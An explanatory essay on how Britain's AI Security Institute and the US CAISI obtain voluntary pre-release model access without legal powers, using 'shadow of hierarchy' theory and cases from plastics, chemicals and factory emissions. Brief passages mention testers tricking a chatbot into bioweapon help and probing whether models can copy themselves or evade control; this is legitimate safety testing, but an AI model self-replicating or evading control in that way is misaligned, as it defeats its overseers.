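# The threat of regulation as leverage for AI safety institutes without legal powers

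## What can the UK and US institutes ask of developers, and what can they compel?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, often before the public can use them. Both date from 2023 and depend on the consent of the companies that build the models. As of December 2026, no statute requires companies to provide models to either body, and neither body can fine a company or delay a release.

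AISI and CAISI are non-statutory bodies, so no act of the legislature established them or gave them powers over firms. Much product testing works differently, and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, draws the comparison with cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. AISI and CAISI can test AI models, provided the developers give them access.

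### What the testers need

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all have testing agreements with the US institute. Before a developer releases a new model, only its staff and the outsiders it chooses can use the model.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release. Testers set the model tasks in areas where a very capable system could do serious harm, and record how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute studies, among other things, how much a model can help with a cyber attack, how well the developer's safeguards prevent misuse, and whether the model can copy itself or evade attempts to control it. Some of this work involves patiently trying to trick the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New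 York Times feature, opens with four experts trying to talk a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, and turning to a custom algorithm when it refuses.

Timing matters because a developer that learns of a risk before release can still retrain the model, tighten a filter or leave a feature out. After release, users are already exposed to the risk. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies.

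The testers also want a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none, which the public never gets. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters on top. When a model refuses a tester's request, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but very little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed for this reason. This is a lot to ask of a company, because it gives outsiders access to the most dangerous version of its model.

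The institutes can also ask for technical information. Many systems now work as agents, which carry out long series of steps without a person prompting each one. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a fuller copy of the Associated Press story, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. He argues that a tester who checks only whether the booking went through can miss a huge mistake made on the way. The tester therefore has to see every step. Knowing how the developer trained the model and which safeguards it plans to ship also helps, and AISI counts "privileged access" to companies' development approaches among its assets.

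### The British institute

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first publicly backed body of its type, as Thian notes in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the department then in charge said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office.

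That department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no longer runs the institute. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, redistributed its functions and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of British government, as the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. The move needed no act of Parliament because the institute is non-statutory, meaning that no act created it. A prime minister can promote, shrink or close such a body by announcement.

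According to the UK government's page *AI Security Institute*, the institute exists to give governments scientific knowledge about the risks of advanced AI. It also conducts research and develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. The page describes no supervisory or enforcement role.

AISI is well funded for a research body. In mid-2026 it reported a budget of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but the article gives no period for the money, so it can't be added to the annual figure. Many of AISI's senior staff came from the companies they now test. Jade Leung, whom the government named vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade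 Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### The American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and placed it inside NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new centre in its title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre signed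 its May 2026 agreements as CAISI, which is still the more convenient abbreviation.

CAISI's present mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, makes it industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. It is to establish "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for back doors in the adversaries' systems. Oddly for a safety tester, it is also to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Developers that work with CAISI are therefore dealing with an office instructed to resist some regulation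 of them.

CAISI receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press estimates that this is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and repeated the estimate at the end of November in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV. The centre has also struggled to keep a director. One hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began to ask why.

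The White House appears to be gaining control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there to work under the president's science and cyber advisers. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources. Critics fear that politics will alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding, but neither outcome would give it new legal powers.

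### What the agreements provide

The US institute has described its arrangements in more detail. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute, now called CAISI, later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, after attitudes in Washington changed, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

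NIST says the agreements let the government evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do related research with the companies. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. Testing can take place in classified settings. Although CAISI had no power to demand access, by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, a substantial number for an office of its size, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased.

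The announcement is less specific about obligations. It contains no minimum testing period, no rule on which models a company must submit, and no consequence for submitting late or not at all. It lists "driving voluntary product improvements" as one purpose, so the developer decides whether to fix any flaw a test exposes. NIST presents the flexible drafting as a way to respond quickly to advances in AI, though it presumably suits the companies too.

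A presidential order of June 2026 added a separate, somewhat more clearly defined federal scheme, which the Federation of American Scientists describes in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Security agencies build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered". For those models, the government asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected "trusted partners". This scheme is also voluntary. Outsiders can't easily judge it because the administration completed its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

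Less is public about the UK institute's terms with developers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists pre-deployment access to leading models among its resources, and it has announced a new research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum is a written statement of what two parties intend to do, and they usually don't intend it to be enforceable in court.

### What happens if a developer says no

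If a company decides not to send a new model to the UK or US institute, neither institute can order it to do so, demand its training records or stop the model's release. Neither can fine the company, and there is no licence to withdraw. If the company does cooperate and the test goes badly, the institute can report what it found and urge a delay, but the company sets the release date. Other parts of government, but not the institutes, have powers that could hurt a developer.

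If a developer refused access, the institutes could still test its model once it was on sale, much as any customer can. They can download and take apart open-weight models without anyone's permission, and both have assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But this is a poor substitute for early access. AISI found that on cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and another recent open model performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Without cooperation, an institute could not test the newest closed models in the weeks before release or without their safeguards, and it would lack the developer's inside knowledge. Those three advantages are most of what makes a government test better than anyone else's.

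The institutes can inform people who hold power. At the end of November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham took the warning to a parliamentary committee and proposed an international agreement for 2027. Although he described the technology as at a "tipping point", he only asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered AISI's expertise to help evaluate their models, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

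The US government also asks rather than compels. In late September, leading developers signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent oversight committee. They have since undertaken to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump calls the accord morally binding. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, wondered what role government testing plays if companies also hire evaluators. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that the companies' commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The signatories are campaigning for a law, but the phrase accurately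 describes the institutes' legal position.

Developers could refuse to cooperate without breaking any law that the institutes enforce, yet five of the leading developers have signed up with CAISI. Cooperation takes staff time, exposes commercial secrets and gives outsiders access to a model with its safeguards removed. It may also lead to a finding that could embarrass the company or make a planned release hard to defend. One explanation political scientists have proposed for why firms cooperate anyway is the "shadow of hierarchy", the idea that they do so voluntarily because they expect government to impose binding rules on them if they don't.

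## How does the prospect of a law produce voluntary cooperation?

The phrase "shadow of hierarchy" comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who used it in 1993 and developed it in his book *Games Real Actors Play* (1997). Kazama's Japanese survey of the idea, *ガバナンス・ネットワークと「ヒエラルキーの影」* (2021), traces it back to a 1975 study of the German federal bureaucracy by Scharpf and Renate Mayntz.

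Mayntz and Scharpf noticed that ministers rarely use their full power to give orders. A minister can in principle settle every dispute between two departments, but lacks the time and often the information, because subordinates control much of what reaches the minister. So the departments negotiate, knowing that either side can take the dispute to the minister and having a fair idea of what the minister would decide. According to Kazama, Scharpf thought this made agreement easier to reach and brought it close to what the minister would have ordered. He compared the unused power to a "fleet in being", a navy that avoids battle but still constrains the enemy because it could sail.

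Scharpf then extended the reasoning to governments and the industries they might regulate. In German environmental policy, the government preferred to let industry set its own rules as long as they worked, and everyone understood that strict legislation would follow if they failed. *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (Scharpf, 1993) argues more generally that negotiators coordinate better inside an existing structure, such as a hierarchy or a network of lasting relationships, than they would as strangers.

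The analogy between a ministry and an industry is imperfect because a minister can settle a dispute between two departments immediately, whereas a government usually needs a legislature's agreement to impose rules on an industry. Kazama doubts that states and private companies have any equivalent of the constant exchange between the top and bottom of a ministry. He also cites the political scientist Töller's objection that governments often choose voluntary agreements because they are unable to impose a law. Firms that know their government is in this position have little reason to fear legislation.

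Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, turned the idea into a question for case studies. They asked whether arrangements between officials and industry can solve problems by themselves or need a shadow of hierarchy, meaning the prospect of the legislative and executive decisions that steer the action of democratic governments. The shadow can include inducements, but it is usually a threat that legislators will pass a law that hurts firms unless the firms change their conduct.

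Because the definition includes executive decisions, a government can also threaten to use powers it already has. Officials can carry out such a threat under an existing law, whereas a legislative threat requires a new one.

### Halfteck's game between legislators and firms

In *Legislative Threats* (2006), the legal scholar Guy Halfteck examines ten cases and uses a game model to explain how a legislative threat changes behaviour. A legislator demands that a firm or an industry change its conduct and threatens a costly law if it refuses. She also implicitly promises to drop the law if it complies. The promise matters as much as the threat, because a firm that expects the law anyway gains nothing by complying.

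The game is "non-cooperative", which means that no outside party enforces the bargain. If the firm refuses to cooperate, the legislator must spend months building a majority for a law she might have preferred not to need. If she would rather drop the matter, a firm that foresees this can safely ignore her.

A threat of regulation changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm believes the threat is sincere and thinks the law is likely enough to pass that avoiding it is worth the effort. A threat may meet only one of these conditions. A backbencher who introduces the same bill every year clearly means it, but she has little chance of passing it. A government with a large majority could pass the bill in weeks, but firms may doubt that it wants to.

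Halfteck considers three things that can make a threat of legislation credible: commitments that legislators make in advance, their reputation, and their emotions. Emotion can help because an angry legislator may press on with a law after it has stopped serving her interests, and firms know this. He also allows for unstated threats. An official may make one just by mentioning that "Parliament is taking an interest."

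Halfteck concludes that the long-term damage legislative threats do to constitutional government outweighs the gains in efficiency. Although voluntary cooperation sounds gentler than a statute, legislators can use a threat to obtain it without the majority they would need to pass a law, and the threat avoids both the presidential veto and review by the courts.

Economists have modelled similar bargains over pollution. In the single-firm model in *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), the firm and the regulator can always reach an agreement that leaves both better off. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely.

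*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a situation closer to that of a government agency, because its regulator can only propose a law, which legislators then pass with some probability. The firm signs an agreement if it costs no more than the expected cost of leaving the matter to the legislature. The regulator may accept less than the law would have required, because the agreement is certain and saves the effort of getting a bill passed.

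### When does cooperation pay?

A simple inequality puts these ideas together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the works above uses it in this form. A firm cooperates if:

> cost of cooperating < (chance of a law if it refuses − chance of a law if it cooperates) × cost of the law to the firm, discounted for delay

Suppose that a developer loses 2 units of value by cooperating with a testing institute, through staff time, exposed secrets and the risk of an embarrassing result. It would lose 20 under a binding law. The developer puts the chance of a law at 0.30 if it refuses and 0.15 if it cooperates, since an accident, an election or another company's misconduct could still produce one. Cooperating therefore reduces its expected loss from a law by 0.15 × 20 = 3. This is more than the 2 it loses by cooperating, so the developer cooperates.

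Now suppose that the same law, with the same chances, would arrive five years later. Companies give less weight to a distant cost than to an immediate one. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the saving of 3 shrinks to 3 ÷ 1.1⁵, or about 1.86, which is less than 2, so the developer refuses. At that rate, any delay beyond about four and a quarter years would change the decision. The threshold is a little over two years at 20%. AI developers may well have high discount rates, since few of them can be sure what they will be selling in five years.

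The inequality also limits what an institute can ask for. With an expected saving of 3, the developer will agree to a request that costs it 2.5 and refuse one that costs 3.5. So an institute with only a weak threat behind it might get a few days with a finished model but not a version with its safeguards removed.

The gap between the two chances matters more than how high they are, as these variations show. Cooperation costs 2 in every case.

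| Case | Chance if it refuses | Chance if it cooperates | Cost of the law | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.30 | 0.15 | 20 | 3 | Cooperates |
| Law five years away | 0.30 | 0.15 | 20 | 1.86 | Refuses |
| Law impossible | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Refuses |
| Law nearly certain | 0.90 | 0.85 | 20 | 1 | Refuses |
| Law certain either way | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 | Refuses |
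| Firm would gain from the law | 0.30 | 0.15 | −5 | −0.75 | Refuses |

The threat of a law gives no leverage if the law is impossible, or if it is certain to pass whatever the firm does. In the second case, cooperation can't prevent the law, so the firm may as well save its 2 until the law takes effect. For this reason, Fleckinger and Glachant have their regulator negotiate first and legislate only if the talks fail. They note that in the opposite order, the firm would have no incentive to make an agreement. Leverage is greatest when a law is certain if the firm refuses to cooperate and impossible if it cooperates, a combination that few governments could promise.

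Even when a law is certain to pass, its contents may still be undecided. If cooperation persuaded ministers to write a law that cost the developer 17 instead of 20, the developer would again save 3. Firms do sometimes act voluntarily to shape a law they can't stop, and an institute can benefit from this incentive until the text of the bill is final.

### What if the firms want the law?

In the last case in the table, a law would benefit the developer by 5 instead of harming it. If the developer cooperates and makes the law less likely, it loses 0.75 in expected benefit on top of the 2 it spends on cooperating, so the threat of regulation gives it no reason to cooperate.

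A company might want binding rules for several reasons. Rivals can undercut a developer that spends money on safety, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes, so a careful developer gains if the law makes everyone spend it. Heavy regulation can also protect large firms from new competitors. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) mention this worry when they argue against over-regulation in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. And an accident at one company could turn the public against the whole industry. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance might raise developers' profits as well as general welfare.

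In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). But a company could support a slower pace and still fear a statute that gives a government tester access to its unreleased models, so whether the prospect of a law leads it to cooperate depends on which law the government has in mind.

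A company that wants a law may cooperate because it believes that showing government testing works will help bring one about. In that case, the institute gets access because the company hopes for regulation, not because of any threat.

### Firms can change the odds

So far the chances of a law have been fixed, but firms can influence them. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the probability of a law as the outcome of a lobbying contest between environmental groups and polluters. A company can therefore lobby instead of cooperating or simply refusing. If the developer in the example could cut the chance of a law from 0.30 to 0.15 by spending 1 on lobbyists, it would get the same reduction that cooperation offered at a cost of 2.

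A firm can also weaken the threat of a law by making improvements before talks begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm that cleans up some of its pollution early leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law. The regulator then puts less effort into passing one, so a law becomes less likely and the firm can get away with a weaker agreement. In the model, this early effort improves welfare if the regulator can only legislate, but reduces it if the regulator goes on to negotiate a voluntary agreement. Similarly, an AI developer's published safety policy, even if sincere, could weaken the government's case for a law and therefore the terms that a testing institute can obtain.

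A factory that cuts its emissions removes part of the reason for a law, but a developer that lets government scientists test its model may give them a reason for one. If the tests find something alarming, the institute will tell ministers, much as AISI's directors did in their November letter to the Prime Minister. A developer can hope that cooperation will make a law less likely if it expects good results, but one that expects bad results has to allow for the possibility that cooperation will make a law more likely. The threat of a law would then discourage cooperation, so the developers that most need testing may have the least reason to agree to it.

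### Why would one firm pay for everyone's benefit?

A law on AI testing would apply to the whole industry, so if one company's cooperation helps prevent the law, its competitors benefit too. This creates a free-rider problem, in which each firm would rather leave the cooperating to the others.

Suppose five developers like the one in the example each lower the chance of a law by 0.03 if they cooperate. If all five cooperate, the chance falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and each spends 2 to save 3. But each developer's own cooperation saves it only 0.03 × 20, or 0.6, so each refuses whatever the others do. All five end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

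A government can reduce the problem by threatening to ask Parliament for a law if even one developer refuses. If developers believed the threat, a single refusal would raise the chance of a law by the full 0.15, so each would have a reason to cooperate as long as it expected the others to. But the government would have to be willing to punish four cooperative companies for the conduct of a fifth, and the companies may doubt that it would.

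Segerson and Miceli find that free riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms, but it doesn't always prevent one. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) studies an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a collective target, and finds that some firms still have an incentive to take part. A few companies' willingness to cooperate is therefore weak evidence that the threat has influenced the rest.

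The least willing company can also affect what the others concede. Under the "toughest firm principle" in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000), the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome when a regulator negotiates with several firms. This may not apply directly to CAISI, which has separate agreements with its five developers, but a developer that learns a rival has given less access will probably ask for the same terms.

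Industry bodies could in principle make their members cooperate, but Börzel (2010) points out in *Governance with/out Government* that they rarely have strong enough sanctions. She argues that when a government is able to step in, companies are less reluctant to make voluntary promises and less tempted to break them. The leading AI developers have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, it has a very long way to go before it could do what the US nuclear industry's self-regulator does. Competitors have to learn to trust each other, stay within antitrust law and make promises that the others believe.

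Han and colleagues built a mathematical model of this temptation in an AI race. Two teams compete for a large prize. In each round, a team can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out its gains. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, private and collective interests conflict in the model when the probability of disaster is between roughly 33% and 78%. In that range, the teams would do better together by being careful, but competition pushes them to be careless. Above it, self-interest is enough to make them careful. Below it, the teams do better together by moving fast, though the model leaves out harm to anyone else.

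The researchers then let the teams promise each other to be safe, with a penalty only for teams that broke their promise. This improved safety in the range where the teams' interests conflict, without discouraging risk-taking where it was favoured in the model. The result depends on the penalty, which either the other team or an outside institution can impose. CAISI's published terms contain no penalty for withdrawing, so any deterrent has to come from elsewhere, possibly from the prospect of a law.

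### Why would a strong government settle for cooperation?

The bargain also works only if the government prefers an agreement to a law. Börzel points out that the shadow of hierarchy gives governments and firms opposite incentives. The more easily a government can impose rules, the more reason firms have to cooperate to avoid them, but the less reason the government has to accept cooperation, because it can get what it wants without sharing control. A weak government would welcome voluntary help but has little to threaten firms with, and it may also fear that powerful companies will bend its policy to their own interests.

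This produces a paradox. Voluntary arrangements are most likely to work in countries with capable governments, where they are least necessary, and least likely to work where the state is too weak to provide an alternative. (Börzel also looks for substitutes for the shadow in such places, including pressure from other governments.)

Even capable governments accept voluntary arrangements, often because they lack knowledge. Héritier and Lehmkuhl list expertise, time and political attention among the things governments are short of when they leave policy to others. They also expect a government's control to weaken as the technology becomes more complex. Frontier AI fits this description well. Britain or the United States could pass a testing law if its politicians agreed on one, but the companies know far more than officials about how their models work, and a law written without that knowledge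 could easily require the wrong tests.

A government may sensibly accept voluntary access now and delay legislation until it knows what to require. If the institute does its job well, the government learns enough to write a competent law, and by Börzel's logic it then needs voluntary cooperation less. A developer that anticipates this may still cooperate to gain time or influence, but it can't assume that cooperating will prevent a law permanently.

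### Whose threat is it?

In Halfteck's game, the person who makes the threat can also vote for the law. AISI and CAISI staff, by contrast, ask for access, but other people decide whether a refusal has consequences.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl analyse such relationships with principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. When a government leaves an industry to regulate itself, the government is the principal and the industry is the agent. A body can be both at once. AISI, for instance, is an agent of the British government and acts as a principal when it asks developers to cooperate on the government's behalf.

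The case studies in their special issue confirm that principals who disagree have less control over their agents. In one, the European Commission's environment department would have preferred legislation while its enterprise department favoured self-regulation by industry, and their disagreement made the threat of a law less credible. Firms in this position can hope that the friendlier department will win, and can help it by supplying arguments and examples of good conduct.

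Political institutions can have a similar effect even when everyone in government means well. Börzel notes that a government finds it harder to change the rules when many "veto players" can block a decision. In the United States, a testing law would normally have to pass both chambers of Congress and get the president's signature. A British government with a secure majority faces fewer obstacles, but a minister still has to persuade colleagues to give the bill parliamentary time.

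Suppose a developer refuses access and the institute reports it. If ministers would respond with a bill six times in ten, and the legislature would pass it half the time, the chance of a law is 0.6 × 0.5, which is the starting figure of 0.30. Now suppose ministers lose interest and would respond only three times in ten. The chance of a law after a refusal falls to 0.15. If other causes, such as an accident, still keep the chance after cooperation at 0.15, the gap is zero and the institute has no leverage, even if its scientists, budget and requests are unchanged.

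An institute that threatens a law also can't promise a developer that cooperation will prevent it, because legislators never agreed to that and may have other reasons to act. Its director can at most tell ministers that the company has been helpful. For CAISI, whose mandate includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, even threatening a law is awkward, since a developer might reasonably wonder whether the centre's superiors want a domestic law at all.

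Dealing with several developers gives the institutes some leverage. Héritier and Lehmkuhl find that in European energy and securities regulation, a principal with several agents tends to have more control over them. An institute that tests models from five companies can compare what each one discloses and tell ministers which is holding back. That makes a refusal more visible, though ministers still have to care about it.

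Executive threats avoid some of these difficulties. A minister or agency that already has a power over a company can use it without waiting for a legislature, so the company has less reason to discount the threat for delay, and fewer people need persuading. The threat can also target only the company that refuses, which removes much of the free-rider problem. But AISI and CAISI don't hold these powers either, so a developer has to estimate what a minister, a president or another agency would do if the developer refused them.

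## What happened in other industries when the threat was strong, weak or withdrawn?

Governments have threatened many industries with regulation, including breakfast cereal makers, hedge funds and Swedish textile firms. Álvarez Ugarte (2026) cites dozens of studies of such threats in *Ruling by bullying* and says that researchers have consistently found them effective. But "effective" can mean either that companies join a voluntary scheme or that they then do what it asks. Joining may take little more than a signature, while complying usually costs money year after year.

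The threat is also likely to be strongest when companies join. Politicians are paying attention then, perhaps because of a scandal, and officials may already be drafting a bill. Once the companies have signed, politicians turn to other problems, and few check whether the companies perform. A developer joins by signing a testing agreement with CAISI, but it performs only when it hands over a new model early enough, and with few enough safeguards, for the test to be useful.

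### European plastics and paper

In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) compared two industries that faced possible European environmental legislation, paper and PVC (the plastic in many water pipes and window frames). They asked whether an industry needs the threat of a law before it will regulate itself, and whether it still needs that threat later to keep its promises.

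They found that the threat of legislation made companies in both industries willing to regulate themselves. Four trade associations covering the PVC industry signed a ten-year Voluntary Commitment in March 2000, which an organisation called Vinyl 2010 ran. The industry promised that by 2010 it would recycle 200,000 tonnes of used PVC a year and halve its use of lead stabilisers, additives that protect the plastic from heat and light. The paper industry also committed to recycling more.

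The promises headed off the legislation, so only a weak threat remained while the companies had to keep them. The paper industry still did well, but the PVC industry did poorly at first. Héritier and Eckert attribute the difference to market incentives. Paper mills want waste paper because it is a cheap raw material, and they would collect much of it without any promise. Recycled PVC has to compete with new PVC, and sorting it takes labour. Vinyl 2010's *Progress Report 2011* (2011) quotes an estimate that a plant recycling mixed rigid PVC handles 350 tonnes per worker a year, compared with 585 tonnes at a plant that takes only pipes.

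Both industries faced a threat that later weakened, so the threat can't easily explain why one did better than the other. The comparison is less useful for showing that the threat caused companies to join, because it lacks an industry that faced no threat. Héritier and Eckert have to rely on the order of events and on what the participants did at the time to show that. Paper and PVC also differ in many ways besides the value of their waste.

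The plastics scheme later recovered. Héritier and Eckert circulated their first version in 2007, three years before the deadline, so the verdict of poor performance holds for the middle of the scheme but not for its end. According to Vinyl 2010, the industry recycled 260,842 tonnes in 2010, up from roughly 40,000 in 1999 and well above its target. The accounting firm KPMG audited the recycling figures. The industry had also cut its use of lead stabilisers in the 15 original countries by about 76%, more than the 50% it had promised.

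But the industry had chosen the target itself. European companies consumed about 5.4 million tonnes of PVC resin in 2010, and the amount recycled was less than 5% of that. This comparison is a little unfair to the industry, because pipes and window frames stay in use for decades before they become waste. Binding law also contributed to some of the progress. Vinyl 2010 credits the industry's move to different plasticisers, the additives that make PVC flexible, partly to official risk assessments and to REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation.

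The industry's work was also overseen by a monitoring committee, where members of the European Commission and the European Parliament sat alongside trade unions, consumer groups and the industry. One of the parliamentarians, Godelieve Quisthoudt-Rowohl, said that companies could judge which targets were realistic but "cannot make it in a vacuum". In their introduction to the special issue in which the study appeared, Héritier and Lehmkuhl conclude that companies need at least a weak shadow of hierarchy to carry out such promises, and that monitoring by campaign groups is not enough. The final PVC figures are compatible with this, but also with the industry simply having needed time to build recycling plants.

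In the same issue, Stijn Smismans examined the European social dialogue, in which employers' organisations and trade unions negotiate agreements on working conditions. He found that the dialogue had depended heavily on the prospect of government action. Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that by the time he wrote, the dialogue looked rather ineffective without that prospect. The two sides could still negotiate, but they achieved less.

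### American factories and toxic emissions

In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm cleans up early to discourage a regulator. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), modelled firms that clean up early to discourage consumers from campaigning for a law. The firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers who want less pollution then decide whether to enter politics, which takes time and money. If they do, they and the firms compete to influence the law.

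An example with invented numbers shows why the firms might cut pollution before a law requires it. Suppose that a law would cut pollution by 10 units, that campaigners value each unit at 1, and that organising a campaign costs them 4. If the firms do nothing, a campaign is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the campaigners, so they organise. If the firms voluntarily cut 6 units, a law would add only 4 more, which just equals the cost of a campaign, so the campaigners have no reason to organise. The firms have cut 6 units instead of 10 and avoided a lobbying fight.

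If organising cost only 1, the firms would have to cut 9 units to deter the campaigners from organising. The amount they cut depends on how hard it is for the campaigners to organise, as well as on how much harm the pollution does. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identify conditions under which such self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the cost of the political fight is counted. In the original example, the campaigners end up with 6 with or without the fight, and the firms gain from self-regulation.

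The three economists then tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They had no direct measure of how likely firms thought new regulation was, so they used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in, reasoning that people who are already organised can campaign more easily. Firms reduced their toxic releases more where membership was higher.

The test measures pollution from factories, so a firm couldn't do well in it just by signing a pledge. Its weakness is that it uses the presence of conservationists in a state as a stand-in for the threat of legislation. A state with many conservationists probably also has customers who avoid polluters, residents who sue them, and employees who would rather not work for them. Any of these could lead a firm to clean up even if it thought a new law had no chance of passing. The result fits the theory, but it can't separate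 fear of legislation from other local pressure.

### When companies sign but don't improve

Other American research is less encouraging. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of tighter regulation. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that its members had to adopt. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the emissions of members and non-members over time. They found no sign that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly.

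King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can free-ride on the scheme's good name. Their comparison doesn't prove that Responsible Care was useless, because members differed from non-members to begin with, and non-members may have cleaned up under the same pressure that produced the scheme. Even so, the threat of regulation was enough to produce a large programme that nearly all the big companies joined, but an outsider could tell very little from membership about who was polluting less.

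In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep their promises to police themselves. They followed American industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They tested whether the facilities that had made this promise to the authorities went on to comply better with the law, and under what conditions.

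Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. One explanation is that companies under threat promise in order to end the pressure, and are less likely to mean it than companies that volunteer. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were the least likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation may be a poor way to reform the worst offenders.

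These threats concerned penalties under an existing law, so they resemble executive threats more than legislative ones. Regulators also tend to threaten the facilities they trust least, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. Still, the findings on inspections and threats are consistent with each other. A threat made at the time of signing may only get a company to sign, while regular inspections continue afterwards, when keeping the promise starts to cost money.

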